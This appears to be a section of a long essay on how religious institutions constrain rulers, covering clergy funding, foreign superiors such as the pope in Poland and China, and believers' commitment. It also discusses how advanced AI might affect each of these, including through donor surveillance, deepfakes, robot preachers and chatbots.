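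Modern states in the Muslim world took over many waqfs. The Ottoman sultan Mahmud II began bringing them under a ministry in 1826, and the officers who seized power in Egypt in 1952 put charitable endowments under government control the following year. Turkey's imams are now civil servants, and in Egypt a ministry pays and supervises most mosque preachers.

Egypt, Turkey and Poland all confiscated religious property. The state replaced the lost income in Egypt and Turkey, while parishioners replaced it in Poland, so the seizure itself may matter less than who pays the clergy afterward. Czechoslovakia's communist government, though atheist, also took church land and then put priests on state salaries in 1949. Clergy on state salaries can still defy the government, as the head of Al-Azhar has, but a village preacher on the same payroll has much less protection if he does.

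### Two churches after a fall in wages

None of these works discusses AI, so the rest of this section is inference. Gifts to religious institutions come mostly from wages, which advanced AI could lower while making the ruler richer.

Imagine two churches, each with 10,000 working members who earn 20,000 a year and running costs of 2 million a year. (The numbers are invented.) Members of the first church cover its costs by each giving 1% of their pay, or 200 a year. The second church covers its costs from an endowment of 50 million, which earns 4% a year and is split equally between company shares and housing rented to local people. Automation then cuts wages in half.

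| Source of income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts, if members still give 1% of their pay | 2.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Gifts, if members give only from what is left after essentials | 2.0 million | 0.33 million |
| Endowment, half in shares and half in housing | 2.0 million | 2.5 million |

The second row assumes that each member spends 8,000 a year on essentials and gives one-sixtieth of the rest. A 50% pay cut shrinks the rest from 12,000 to 2,000, which reduces gifts by 83%. In the third row, dividends double because companies spend less on wages, while rents halve because tenants earn less. An endowment entirely in local housing would bring in 1 million, no more than the gifts in the first row.

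Lower wages would also reduce the churches' costs. If each church spends 1.4 million of its budget on pay, and its clergy and staff accept the same 50% cut as everyone else, it needs 1.3 million. The gift-funded church still cannot pay its bills, while the endowed one has money to spare.

But an endowment is also worth seizing. Over ten years the endowed church would collect 25 million, and the church with the more generous donors 10 million. If the ruler confiscated the endowment after four years, both churches would collect the same amount, and if the ruler seized it earlier, the endowed church would collect less. The Polish Church kept its estates for about five years after the war. A church could hold its shares abroad, but it would then have to get the income into the country past banks the ruler controls.

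Religious institutions might also find it harder to bring in money from abroad. East Germany let Western church money in because the country was short of coal and hard currency. A ruler whose machines provided plenty of both would lose little by blocking foreign donations.

An endowment can also weaken the link between clergy and members. Becker and Pfaff draw on Adam Smith's point that clergy with an established position have less reason to work at attracting and keeping followers. The same might happen to clergy with a large investment income, whereas a church that lives on gifts has to keep its members willing to give.

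### Watching who gives

Coins in a collection plate don't identify the giver, but a card or phone payment records the payer, the recipient, the amount and the time. If a church collects donations through a registered account, the bank doesn't need AI to list the donors or block the account. Nicaragua's government, for example, has frozen church accounts.

Members could respond by paying a priest's cousin or a friendly shopkeeper, who would pass the money on. AI would help a ruler most in finding these indirect payments. A program could search for people who receive many small payments around the time of services, compare the payers with phone locations near the church, read the messages attached to the payments, and trace where the money goes next. It would make mistakes, since a bakery next door to a church also receives many small payments on a Sunday morning. Such mistakes would bother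 a ruler who wanted to avoid angering loyal citizens, but might not bother one who wanted to frighten people.

Small donors used to be protected by their numbers because the police could not visit them all. An automated system could send every donor a warning or hold up every payment at almost no cost. It could also block gifts only to the one parish that pays prisoners' lawyers. Other priests would probably take this as a warning, and most churchgoers would have nothing to protest about because their own parishes would be unaffected.

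Donating in cash would avoid much of this surveillance as long as cash stayed in common use. Members could also give food, rooms or time, and people without jobs might have more time to give.

### Doing more with less

AI could also reduce what a church needs to spend. A few people with good software could now keep an index like the Wrocław relief committee's, draft appeals for prisoners and translate reports for human rights groups abroad. Church newspapers, broadcasts and school lessons would also be cheaper to produce. East German churches printed their newspapers on state presses, which, as Ramet notes, made it easy for the authorities to check them before publication. A church that publishes online avoids the state's printers, though the ruler can still block its website.

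These savings have limits. A church would still have to pay for roof repairs, food parcels and its priests' living expenses. If it used an AI service that the ruler licensed, it could lose access overnight or expose the names in its files, so running a model on its own computers would be safer. The ruler could also use AI to do legal work and produce propaganda cheaply.

### Which money is most exposed

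State salaries give a church no independence that AI could reduce. Among the other forms of income, members' gifts look the most exposed to AI, because it threatens both the wages that fund them and the anonymity of the givers. An endowment inside the country is the easiest to confiscate, but a ruler can do that without AI, as the Polish government did in 1950. Transfers from abroad depend mainly on whether the ruler still needs foreign money or goods.

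This ranking depends heavily on wages falling, which is far from certain. Earlier automation destroyed many jobs, but wages rose in the long run because machines made the remaining work more productive and people moved into new kinds of work. Advanced AI might be different because it could do much of the new work too. Even so, wages could rise for years in jobs that still needed people, and cheaper goods would make a smaller wage go further. If wages did not fall, monitoring would be the main threat to gifts, and a church whose members gave in cash might notice little change.

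A government might also replace lost wages with benefits. Church members could then have as much to give as before, but the money would come from the ruler. If the benefits were paid digitally, the ruler could attach conditions, including a ban on donations to unapproved groups. This could cut off a church's income without touching the church's own accounts.

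## Leaders appointed from abroad

When Poland's government detained Cardinal Wyszyński in 1953, it could not make anyone else primate, because only the pope could do that.

A religious superior abroad limits a ruler in three ways. Believers will not accept loyalists whom the ruler appoints to the top posts. The superior is beyond the reach of the police and can say what local clergy dare not. And if the ruler arrests a bishop, foreign newspapers and governments take up the case. Most of the evidence comes from the Catholic Church, but other religions have superiors abroad too. In 1995 the Dalai Lama, who lives in India, named a six-year-old boy in Tibet as the new Panchen Lama, the second-ranking figure in his school of Buddhism. The Chinese government took the boy into custody and installed another, whom many Tibetans still refuse to recognize.

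### Poland's decree on church posts

In September 1945, Poland's communists began to loosen the Church's ties to Rome by repudiating the Concordat, the country's 1925 treaty with the Vatican. Valkenier's *The Catholic Church in Communist Poland* explains that they accused the Vatican of having broken the treaty by letting German bishops administer church territory in Poland. They also objected that the Vatican would not create permanent dioceses in the lands Poland gained from Germany in 1945 until West Germany recognized the new border. The Vatican's stance made it easy to portray Polish priests as servants of a foreign power.

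In 1951 the government removed the five administrators who ran the Church in these lands and forced local clergy to elect replacements. Wyszyński gave the replacements church authority to avoid reprisals, according to Przystanek Historia's *Katolicy w komunizmie*.

The government extended its control over church appointments to the whole country with a decree of February 9, 1953. Under the decree, as described in Marek's *Enslavement of the Church in Poland in 1953* (2019), the Church needed the state's prior consent to create or abolish a church post, or to appoint, transfer or dismiss anyone in one. The cabinet's inner council ruled on bishops, and provincial councils ruled on everyone else. Clergy had to swear loyalty to the state, and officials could have a priest removed on suspicion of activity against public order, or of "supporting or shielding" such activity. Rules issued in May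 added a questionnaire about each priest's military service and political memberships.

Within a month, officials were giving bishops lists of priests to dismiss, sometimes immediately and sometimes within three to five days, with no charges and no appeal. They also demanded the oath from priests already in their posts, although the decree required it only of new ones.

The bishops first tried to limit the damage by arguing over legal definitions. When that failed, they sent the government a memorandum dated May 8, now known by its phrase *Non possumus*, "we cannot". In it they rejected the decree and said they would rather leave posts empty than give them to unworthy men. According to polishfreedom.pl's *Non possumus! Memorial of the Polish Episcopate to the communist authorities*, they delivered it to the party leader, Bolesław Bierut, several days later and did not publish it.

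That September a military court tried Bishop Czesław Kaczmarek of Kielce for spying for the Vatican and the United States. Bierut had asked Moscow whether a public trial was wise, because he feared the reaction abroad. Four days after the trial ended, the government detained Wyszyński. It planned a show trial for him too but dropped the plan. Wyszyński credited his secretary, Bishop Antoni Baraniak, who was also under arrest, with this. Marek thinks the mood of the public and the clergy may also have played a part.

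By then ten of the country's 25 dioceses and similar districts had no lawful head. The remaining bishops, under threat of further arrests, chose a new chairman and took the oath. The government enforced the decree for three years, often going beyond its terms, and the pope's right to appoint bishops did little to stop it. Marek thinks the Church might have stayed under state control permanently if Poland's politics had not changed in October 1956.

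That month Władysław Gomułka took over the party during a national crisis and needed someone to help calm the country. Wyszyński was still primate, and he was able to set conditions for his return to Warsaw. The government released him on October 28 and repealed the 1953 decree. A new decree on December 31 let the Church choose its own candidates again but allowed the state to object to them. *Działania Konferencji Episkopatu Polski podejmowane w latach siedemdziesiątych* (Stępień, 2014) covers how the bishops were still dealing with this decree two decades later.

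### Who proposes and who objects

An invented example shows the difference between the two decrees, using the same reasoning that political scientists apply to vetoes in legislatures. Every priest has a score from 0, for one who would do whatever the party asked, to 10, for one who would defy it openly. The government would rather leave a diocese empty than accept anyone above 6, and the pope would rather leave it empty than appoint anyone below 3.

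Both sides would accept anyone from 3 to 6. If the Church proposes and the government can only object, the Church can get a 6. If the government proposes and the pope can only object, the government can get a 3. The range also depends on how willing each side is to leave a post empty. When the Polish bishops said they preferred vacancies to unworthy men, they were in effect trying to raise the lower limit.

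A veto also depends on officials judging candidates correctly. By most accounts, Polish officials turned down several candidates for archbishop of Kraków in 1963 before accepting Karol Wojtyła, a philosopher who seemed less political than Wyszyński. In October 1978 the cardinals elected him pope, and he took the name John Paul II.

### The papal visit of June 1979

John Paul II wanted to visit Poland in May 1979 for the anniversary of the death of St. Stanislaus, a bishop killed by a king. The government disliked the symbolism and made him come in June. Edward Gierek, the party leader, later recalled that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had advised him not to let the pope in at all. Gierek thought he could not turn away a Polish pope.

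The visit lasted nine days. On June 2 the pope said Mass on Warsaw's Victory Square before a crowd of at least a quarter of a million, and prayed for the Holy Spirit to renew the face of "this land". He did not call for protests. Estimates of how many people saw him in person during the visit range from several million to more than ten million, in a country of about 35 million.

Church volunteers kept order while the police mostly stayed back. State television kept its cameras on the pope and the clergy and avoided showing how large the crowds were, but this could not fool the people who had been in them. Most Poles probably knew already that their neighbors disliked the government. What the visit taught them was that the neighbors would turn out, in enormous numbers, and that everyone else now knew it too. This is the assurance that nervous protesters lack in Chilton and Versteeg's account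 of collective action. (Applying it to the visit is an inference.)

Fourteen months after the pope's visit, strikers hung his portrait on the gates of the Gdańsk shipyard. The visit probably explains the strikers' confidence and discipline better than it explains why they stopped work. Polish workers had also struck in 1970 and 1976, without a papal visit, and the 1980 strikes that led to Solidarity began over meat prices and the firing of a popular crane operator.

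A pope can also restrain or remove clergy who oppose a ruler. The Vatican criticized the Philippine bishops in 1986 just after they denounced Marcos's election. In the early 1970s Pope Paul VI removed Cardinal József Mindszenty as head of the Hungarian Church, against the cardinal's wishes, to improve relations with the communist government.

### The agreement with China

China's communists went further than Poland's and built a Catholic organization of their own. From the late 1950s it consecrated bishops without the pope's approval, while other Catholics worshipped illegally under bishops loyal to Rome. In September 2018 the Vatican and Beijing signed a provisional agreement on appointing bishops and kept the text secret. Pope Francis also lifted the excommunication of seven bishops consecrated without papal approval.

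The agreement gives the pope the final say and Chinese authorities a role in proposing candidates, according to Reuters' *Second Chinese bishop in week ordained under Vatican-Beijing deal* (2026). In practice the pope accepts or refuses a candidate already named with the Communist Party's consent, according to *Erneut Bischof in China in Abstimmung mit dem Vatikan eingesetzt* by Kathpress, an Austrian Catholic news agency. This reverses the order of Poland's 1956 decree, and in the example above it would produce a 3 rather than a 6. Kathpress likewise concludes that only priests in line with the party become bishops.

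The Vatican and Beijing renewed the agreement in 2020, 2022 and 2024, the last time for four years (Kathpress, *Neuer Bischof in China von Papst und Peking anerkannt*). Leo XIV, pope since May 2025, has kept it in place. In July 2026 Joseph Chang Yanfeng became bishop of Chifeng, a diocese in Inner Mongolia that had lacked a bishop for 20 years (Shi 2026, *Vatican, Beijing agree on new China bishop as ordination fills 20-year vacancy*). He had already run the diocese as administrator for almost five years. A second Inner Mongolian bishop followed within a week, and an archbishop of Chongqing in September.

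Vatican officials defend the agreement in modest terms. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, told journalists in November 2026 that it was imperfect, like all agreements, and that the aim was to improve it (Limbu, 2026, *Cardinal Parolin confirms Pope Leo's approval of China bishop appointments*). Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit and Vatican official, argues that religious diplomacy keeps channels open that politics has closed (Kathpress, *Jesuit Spadaro zieht positive Bilanz zum China-Abkommen des Vatikans*). The agreement has also filled empty posts with bishops whom both sides recognize.

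Critics such as Cardinal Joseph Zen, the retired bishop of Hong Kong, see the Vatican's agreement with Beijing on appointing bishops as a betrayal of the Catholics who suffered for refusing to join the official church. The pope's veto is also a weak check if Beijing expects him to give in. In April 2023 Beijing installed a bishop in Shanghai without the approval of Pope Francis, who confirmed the appointment three months later.

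The agreement may also affect what popes say. Although the Chinese government cannot jail the pope, it can jail his priests, which gives a pope who wants to protect them a reason to keep quiet. Francis rarely criticized Beijing in public, though no one outside the Vatican can be sure why.

The Chinese government agreed to share the choice of bishops with the pope, although it could have kept choosing them alone. The most likely reason is that many Chinese Catholics would not accept a bishop without the pope's approval. The pope's power over appointments in China therefore depends on believers' willingness to reject the government's choice.

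### Churches with no superior abroad

The Russian Orthodox Church governs itself, so a ruler who controls its leaders has no higher church authority to deal with. After the patriarch died in 1700, Peter the Great left the post empty, and in 1721 he replaced it with a council that a lay official soon supervised on his behalf. The Church restored the patriarchate in 1917, just as the Bolsheviks took power. In 1927 its acting head, Metropolitan Sergius, declared loyalty to the Soviet state, but the government went on arresting and killing clergy. By 1939 only four bishops in the country were still free and in office.

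Stalin then restored the church's leadership when he needed support for the war. On September 4, 1943, he received Sergius and two other senior clerics, and four days later 19 bishops elected Sergius patriarch. Stalin did not need a pope's approval, and he gave up very little in return.

Patriarch Kirill, who heads the Russian Orthodox Church, supports Russia's war in Ukraine. In 2023, a church court defrocked a Moscow priest, Ioann Koval, for replacing the word "victory" with "peace" in a prayer that Kirill had ordered. The patriarch of Constantinople, who is first in honor among Orthodox leaders but has no power over the Russian Church, restored Koval to the priesthood. Koval could then serve abroad, but he did not get his Moscow parish back.

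The lack of a foreign superior probably doesn't fully explain the Russian Church's support for Putin. The Church has identified itself with the state for centuries, and many of its clergy may support him sincerely. East Germany's Protestants had no superior abroad either, and they sheltered an opposition for years. Argentina's bishops answered to the pope and still welcomed a military coup.

### A pope on artificial intelligence

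*Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, is about AI. His discussion of power is mostly about companies. He writes that states largely directed innovation in the past, but the main drivers now are private, often transnational firms with more resources than many governments. When a few of these firms control platforms, data and computing power, he argues, that power tends to escape public oversight.

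Leo's main argument against this concentration is subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that higher authorities should not take over what individuals, families, local communities and the organizations between them and the state can do themselves. Popes developed the principle largely with the state in mind, but Leo applies it to technology companies, which he treats as the highest level of power in digital life. He wants independent checks, openness about algorithms, fair access to data and ways to appeal. He also lists religious institutions among the bodies that should have a say in how data and digital systems affect people's lives.

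He is also wary of letting the makers of AI systems choose the systems' values, and argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people decide which values those are. He wants to "disarm" AI, which includes rejecting the idea that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". This would apply equally to a ruler who owned the AI systems, though he doesn't aim it at dictators in particular.

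Leo can call for legal frameworks and oversight, but governments would have to create them, and he says himself that the Church does not claim to take over the work of politics. In September 2026 he told reporters that concerns about AI going rogue were not "fake news", after President Donald Trump had called them a hoax (Associated Press' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026)). He made the case again in December, to Nobel laureates (OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* (2026)). Contradicting an elected American president carries little risk, so the September remark is a weak test of whether a pope can speak when local clergy cannot.

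John Paul II also had only words in 1979, but he was speaking in Poland to millions of people whose labor the government needed, in a country with a parish in every district. Leo has a worldwide audience but no comparable crowd with a shared demand. His encyclical may still influence what Catholic voters, officials and bishops think it is right to accept, but that kind of influence is slow and hard to measure, and it would be of limited help to a bishop facing imminent arrest.

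### Vetting and private messages

None of these sources examines how AI would affect a foreign superior's authority over clergy, so what follows is inference. AI does not change who has the right to appoint clergy. Catholics, for example, will not regard a bishop as lawful unless the pope approves him, however capable a ruler's AI is.

AI could help the ruler use the veto better, though. Polish officials accepted Wojtyła because they misjudged him. A system that had analyzed a priest's sermons and everything he had written in twenty years might have flagged him as a risk. But it would still be predicting how he would behave in a job he had never held. Óscar Romero seemed a safe conservative when he became archbishop of San Salvador in 1977, and within months he became the government's best-known critic.

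A ruler could use intercepted church messages to influence the choice of bishops. Before the pope names a bishop, his ambassador usually asks local clergy and lay people about the candidates in confidence. A ruler who could read the replies would know who had recommended whom, and might also learn the least suitable candidate the pope would accept and propose that one. In July 2020 the security company Recorded Future reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had targeted the Vatican in the months before its agreement with China on appointing bishops came up for renewal. AI would make it practical to translate and read all the stolen messages instead of a selection.

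### Forged statements

In May 2025, within weeks of Pope Leo's election, a 36-minute video appeared on YouTube in which he seemed to praise Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. DW's *Fact check* (2025) explains that the video's makers took footage of a real papal audience and altered his lip movements to match an AI-generated speech. A disclaimer calling the video fiction appeared below a long block of text. According to Catholic News Agency's *Fact check*, the video had nearly a million views before the Vatican's news site published a warning about it.

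Forged papal statements predate AI deepfakes. Before the American election of 2016, a website invented a story that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump, according to PolitiFact. A Russian campaign was still using old methods in the autumn of 2026, when it circulated fake news videos under the names of Agence France-Presse and an Italian newspaper. In one, the pope's secretary supposedly told President Emmanuel Macron of France to resign, according to IDMO's *La Russia diffonde notizie false sul Papa per screditare i leader europei* (2026). AI adds a convincing voice and face, in any language and at very little cost.

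Fakes are harder to dismiss when they resemble something true. In October 2026, fake AI-generated pictures of Pope Leo XIV collapsing circulated when he had in fact been diagnosed with cancer and was awaiting a lung operation (Wannenmacher 2026, *Papst Leo XIV.: Kollaps-Bilder sind KI-Fälschungen*).

A forged message that comes at the right moment only needs to be believed for a few hours. If a message in Cardinal Sin's voice had told everyone to go home at eleven on the first night of the 1986 uprising, Filipinos would have had little reason to doubt it, since he had apparently changed his advice once that evening. A ruler can also dismiss a genuine statement as a fake.

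Catholic News Service reported that the Vatican advises people to check quotations against the texts on its website. This works poorly where the ruler blocks the site. An older method is for priests to read a bishop's letter aloud to people who know them. The priests must have received the real letter, and people must wait until Sunday to hear it, but a forger would have to deceive or recruit thousands of clergy to spread a fake letter this way. A digital signature, a code that only the sender can produce but anyone can check, would be faster, but parishes would need the means to check it before a crisis began.

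### Reaching believers directly

AI could also help a superior abroad reach followers. In 1937 Pope Pius XI criticized the Nazi government in an encyclical written in German instead of the usual Latin. Couriers carried it to the parishes, printers copied it in secret, and priests read it from their pulpits on Palm Sunday. The police then closed presses that had printed it. A pope today can publish in minutes, but translation still takes people and time. The Vatican's page for Leo XIV's encyclical offers it in nine languages, including Russian and Arabic but not Chinese. AI could produce the missing translations, or a spoken version in a local dialect, on the day of publication.

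The ruler would still control most networks inside the country. Satellite links, shortwave radio and files passed by hand can get around this, though using them may be risky. Broadcasting past the local clergy also has a drawback, because a family that hears the pope alone at home, unlike the crowds of 1979, doesn't learn that everyone else heard him too.

### A ruler who needs less from abroad

Foreign attention protects clergy only if the ruler wants something from foreigners. Bierut worried about reactions abroad but put a bishop on trial anyway. Gierek, who depended on Western loans, let in a pope whom Moscow distrusted. If AI made a ruler self-sufficient, he could ignore a protest from the Vatican or a foreign parliament as easily as he could block foreign donations. In the bargaining example, he could leave dioceses empty for longer and hold out for more obedient bishops.

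Few rulers are likely to be that self-sufficient. Making advanced chips requires equipment and materials from many countries, and most governments would have to buy the chips, and perhaps the AI models, from abroad. AI could therefore make these governments more dependent on foreign goodwill. But the suppliers would be a few governments and companies, and a jailed bishop would benefit only if they cared enough to make his release a condition of the sale.

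## Believers willing to bear costs

A pope's veto over bishops does little to constrain a ruler if believers accept the bishops the ruler chooses, and a parish can fund itself through donations only if people keep giving when it is risky. Independent funding and superiors abroad therefore depend partly on committed believers to work as checks.

A church's membership figures are a poor guide to how many of its members would take risks for it. Suppose one church has a million members and 1% of them would risk their jobs to attend a forbidden service, while another has 100,000 members and 20% of them would. The larger church can bring out 10,000 people and the smaller one 20,000. People who worship together every week, unlike those who come only at Christmas, also learn who still attends when the police are outside and whom they can trust with a message or a key, at least until an informer joins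 them.

Sacrifices by some believers also seem to keep others committed. Researchers who study how beliefs spread call such sacrifices credibility-enhancing displays, meaning acts that would cost too much if a person did not believe what they professed. The standard example is eating a blue mushroom to show that it isn't poisonous. Fasting and priestly celibacy may work in the same way. Jackson, Yam and colleagues, in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, review surveys in which people who saw more of this behavior as children were more religious as adults, and those who left their religion had stayed in it longer. The surveys cannot fully separate the effect of these examples from that of growing up in a religious home. If the theory is right, a ruler who jails a respected priest may strengthen the faith of his parishioners. (This is an inference.)

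### Faith and nation in Poland and the Philippines

Believers may endure more for a church if leaving it feels like betraying their country. *Making Godly Nations*, by Grzymala-Busse and Slater, studies Poland and the Philippines, where this is so. Close to 80% of Poles and Filipinos say that being Catholic is important to being truly Polish or Filipino, and about as many attend church at least once a month. In the early 1990s, over 80% of Poles and over 90% of Filipinos had a good deal of confidence in the Church.

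Grzymala-Busse and Slater date the full fusion of Catholic faith and Polish nation to after 1945, though many Poles believe that their nation was always Catholic. Between the world wars, less than two-thirds of the population was ethnically Polish and Catholic, and anticlerical parties were popular. The Church had also often sided with the Prussian and Austrian empires when they ruled parts of Poland. Genocide, expulsions and new borders then left a country that was over 95% Polish, under a government most Poles regarded as Moscow's. Each attack on the Church made it look more like the nation's ally, a process Grzymala-Busse and Slater call fusion by struggle. The communists took away the Church's schools and hospitals, so it earned its authority mainly by standing up to them, and it passed on its version of Polish history in catechism classes and student chaplaincies.

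Spanish conquerors brought Catholicism to the Philippines, so the Church there could not begin as a defense against foreigners. For three centuries friars were more or less the colonial government. The Church gained its authority by doing work that weak states left undone, which Grzymala-Busse and Slater call fusion by substitution. A 1900 report to U.S. President William McKinley described parish priests who inspected the primary schools and ran the boards of health and charity. The Americans built only a thin administration, and the independent governments after 1946 taxed little and provided few services, so poor Filipinos kept relying on church-run institutions. Even rebels against Spain had used Catholic language. Andres Bonifacio, who founded the revolutionary movement of the 1890s, compared the suffering of Filipinos to Christ's. Under Marcos the Church also struggled against the state,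 as in Poland, but by then it could draw on centuries of loyalty, which helps explain the crowds of 1986.

Grzymala-Busse and Slater studied two of the most Catholic nations on earth to explain how they became so, rather than why other countries did not. Two successes cannot show how often a church gains from a hostile state. The East German government was also hostile, secular and dependent on Moscow, but it emptied the churches.

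### How East Germany broke confirmation

In 1950 East Germany was still an overwhelmingly Protestant country, at least on paper. The table uses figures from Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf (2020), in *Can the State Accelerate the Secular Transition?*

| East Germany | Early 1950s | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Protestants, share of population | 80.5% | 24.0% (1990) |
| People with no religion | 7.6% | 69.3% (1990) |
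| Babies baptized | 85.8% | 28.3% (1970) |
| 14-year-olds confirmed | about 80% | 33.2% (1958) |
| 14-year-olds taking the Jugendweihe | under 1% | 99% (1960) |

The Jugendweihe, or youth dedication, was a secular coming-of-age ceremony that freethinkers had invented in the nineteenth century. The East German party rejected the ceremony in 1950 but later adopted it under Soviet pressure, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Two Pledges for the Jugendweihe (1955/1958)*. From 1954 it offered the ceremony to children at the same age and time of year as Protestant confirmation, after a similar year of classes. The children pledged loyalty to the state and received a book that, as Ramet notes, described religion as a tool for oppressing the masses. Afterward, adults addressed the children with the formal *Sie*, and many of the children had their first glass of alcohol.

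Few families chose the ceremony at first. In 1958 the government put heavy pressure on them through schools, workplaces and leisure organizations, and that year 74% of 14-year-olds took part. Officials ridiculed families who refused and often kept their children out of higher education. Stolz and colleagues think that even religious parents gave way because they did not want to sacrifice their children's prospects. The ceremony also became a common family celebration, which made taking part pleasant.

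Numbers probably protected the families who refused, until too many others gave in. While most children were still being confirmed, the state could not keep them all out of the universities without leaving lecture halls empty. Once most had taken the pledge, it could easily punish the rest. (This is an inference, but it fits the speed of the collapse.)

The bishops disagreed about how to respond. Most followed Otto Dibelius, the bishop of Berlin-Brandenburg, who insisted that a child could not have both ceremonies, even if this made the church smaller. Moritz Mitzenheim, the bishop of Thuringia, thought this rule would drive people away needlessly. Others proposed moving confirmation to age 17 or dropping it.

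The losses then continued without much further pressure, because parents who had grown up without religion had none to pass on. In 1992, 31.6% of East Germans born in the 1940s said they had never had a religion, compared with 77.4% of those born in the 1960s.

West Germany is a good comparison because the two halves of the country had been fairly similar and nobody chose a side for religious reasons when the Allies drew the border. The share of West Germans without a religion rose only from 3.7% in 1950 to about 11% or 12% in 1990. East Germany's regions had been slightly less religious before the war, and believers may have been more likely to flee west before the Berlin Wall went up. But Stolz and colleagues calculate that even if every emigrant had been religious, their departure would have raised East Germany's share without a religion by only 1.7 percentage points, while the share rose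 by 17.6 points in those years.

Members who stayed may have been more committed than those who left. Ramet gives figures for the church in the province of Anhalt:

- Members fell from 422,800 in 1955 to 130,000 in 1985, or by 69%.
- Confirmations fell from 6,311 to 549, or by 91%.
- Communions fell from 56,591 to 32,531, or by only 43%.

Communions per member thus nearly doubled. This may partly reflect changes in how often churches offered communion, but it would help explain how a shrinking church could shelter peace groups in the 1980s.

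Polish Catholics also faced discrimination, yet few left the Church. Leaving seemed like siding with Moscow, whereas East Germans could skip confirmation without being any less German. This explanation follows from Grzymala-Busse and Slater's argument, though they do not discuss East Germany at length. The Jugendweihe may also simply have been a cleverer policy than anything the Polish government tried.

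### Does automation weaken belief?

The East German government set out to weaken religion, but AI might weaken it without anyone intending that. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that people turn to religion partly for practical help, for example when they are ill or short of money. Robots and AI can seem to offer the same help, and to give humans powers that earlier technology did not.

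Jackson and colleagues first compared 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, using Gallup polls in which over two million people said whether religion was an important part of their daily lives. The share who said yes fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many industrial robots (one standard deviation above average) but barely changed in countries with few (one standard deviation below). This difference held after they controlled for population, income per head, mobile phones, access to electricity, and attitudes toward matters such as divorce and abortion.

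They found nearly the same difference among more than a million respondents in 110 American metropolitan areas between 2008 and 2016. Religion again declined by about 3% per decade where the number of robots had grown fast, and did not change significantly where the number had grown slowly. The effect remained after they controlled for income, unemployment, population and how often people moved house.

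The third study followed individuals in New Zealand. Between 2009 and 2020, 69,021 people answered a survey at least once about their jobs and whether they believed in God. Jackson and colleagues estimated each person's exposure to AI from how important programming was in their occupation. For people one standard deviation above average, the odds of believing in God were 45% lower. Income, age, gender, political conservatism and exposure to other sciences did not explain this difference. But people who dislike religion may also be drawn to programming, so changes within the same person are more informative. Those changes were much smaller, with an odds ratio of 0.98 among 5,542 people who had answered at least six times, where 1 would mean no change.

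At a food factory in Indonesia that was introducing AI, 238 employees, most of them Muslim, reported how often they had used it in the past week. A week later, those who had used it more tended to give religion less importance and practice it somewhat less than their coworkers did (a correlation of −0.24). The correlation weakened to −0.19 after controlling for how religious employees had been at the start, but remained statistically significant. Because the two surveys measured religiosity with different questions, they do not directly show that anyone became less religious.

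The fifth study was the only experiment. Jackson and colleagues randomly assigned 1,371 people to read about three advances in AI or three pieces of science on matching subjects, and asked whether each had strengthened their religious conviction or made them feel closer to God. The AI group scored 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale. The gap was 1.05 points among religious participants and not statistically significant among the others. AI readers were also less likely to connect what they had read with the laws of nature, which statistically accounted for the whole gap between the two groups' scores.

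The experiment's result may have come from the science texts raising conviction rather than the AI texts lowering it. One science text explained photosynthesis, which may well make a believer feel closer to God, while its AI counterpart was about internet-connected farm equipment. A third group that read about neither science nor AI would have helped to settle this. The experiment also measured a reaction of a few minutes, which may have worn off later the same day.

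The other four studies are correlational, so "explains" in the title is too strong. Countries with many robots also tend to have older and better-educated populations, and the main country models did not control for age or schooling. Few of the people Gallup interviewed could have worked beside an industrial robot, and most programmers in 2009 did not work with AI. Still, some effect is plausible, because the studies used different measures in very different places and their results were in the same direction.

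If the technologies in these studies did weaken religion, they did so slowly. Confirmation in East Germany fell more in one year than religion would in a century at 3% per decade. Advanced AI would be far more capable than any of these technologies, so its effect could be larger. But it might mostly affect people who are only mildly attached to religion. None of the five studies measured who would hide a dissident or go to prison, and a ruler would have to worry about those people.

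### Robot preachers

AI could also affect commitment by taking over some of the clergy's work. Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, has a robot called Mindar that delivers a 25-minute sermon. After 398 visitors heard either Mindar or a human priest, Jackson and colleagues gave each of them 1,000 yen (about eight dollars) and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Of those who heard the priest, 80% gave something, compared with 68% of those who heard the robot. Visitors also rated the robot as less credible. But the researchers did not assign visitors to a preacher at random, the sermons differed, and fewer of Mindar's listeners believed in God to begin with (39% against 62%). The difference in donations remained when the researchers controlled for belief and earlier gifts.

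A study at a Taoist temple in Singapore was a better test. Over two weeks, a robot preached on randomly chosen days and a human preached the same text on the others. On the robot's days, the 239 visitors gave less money, were less willing to hand out leaflets and thought both the preacher and the temple less credible. In the third study, 274 people, mostly Christians, read a sermon online that one of the researchers had written. Those who believed an AI had written it expected to feel less committed to their church and their faith (5.4 against 6.4 on a ten-point scale).

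These results fit the theory of credibility-enhancing displays. A robot gives up nothing by being celibate, and nobody can admire it for going to prison. A church that used AI to write its sermons might therefore save money but lose some of the loyalty it needs. If a ruler replaced troublesome priests with machines, attendance at services might fall, but he might accept that.

The experiments measured only small donations and intentions after a single sermon, and people may get used to machines. Some already like them. In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, let visitors talk to an AI version of Jesus in its confessional. About two-thirds of those who left feedback described a spiritual experience, although people who choose to talk to such a machine are probably more open to it than the average churchgoer.

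### Asking a chatbot instead of a priest

Religious chatbots can reach far more people than robot preachers ever will. By late 2025, users had downloaded the Christian app Bible Chat more than 30 million times. Downloads are a poor measure of regular use, and many people ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT religious questions, so nobody has a good count of how many people use chatbots for religion.

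It is also unclear how often chatbots replace clergy. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana 2026) analyzed Reddit discussions in which people described taking loneliness, distress and spiritual doubts to chatbots. Some used chatbots alongside friends, therapists and religious communities, while others used them as a replacement. Reddit users are not typical of believers, and the study did not try to measure how common such replacement was. It lists the attractions of chatbots as constant availability, freedom from judgment and the fact that users owe them nothing in return. Congregations expect a good deal from their members, which is partly why members become willing to take risks for one another. Someone who gets good spiritual advice from a chatbot may be just as devout, but won't meet people that way who would help if the police came.

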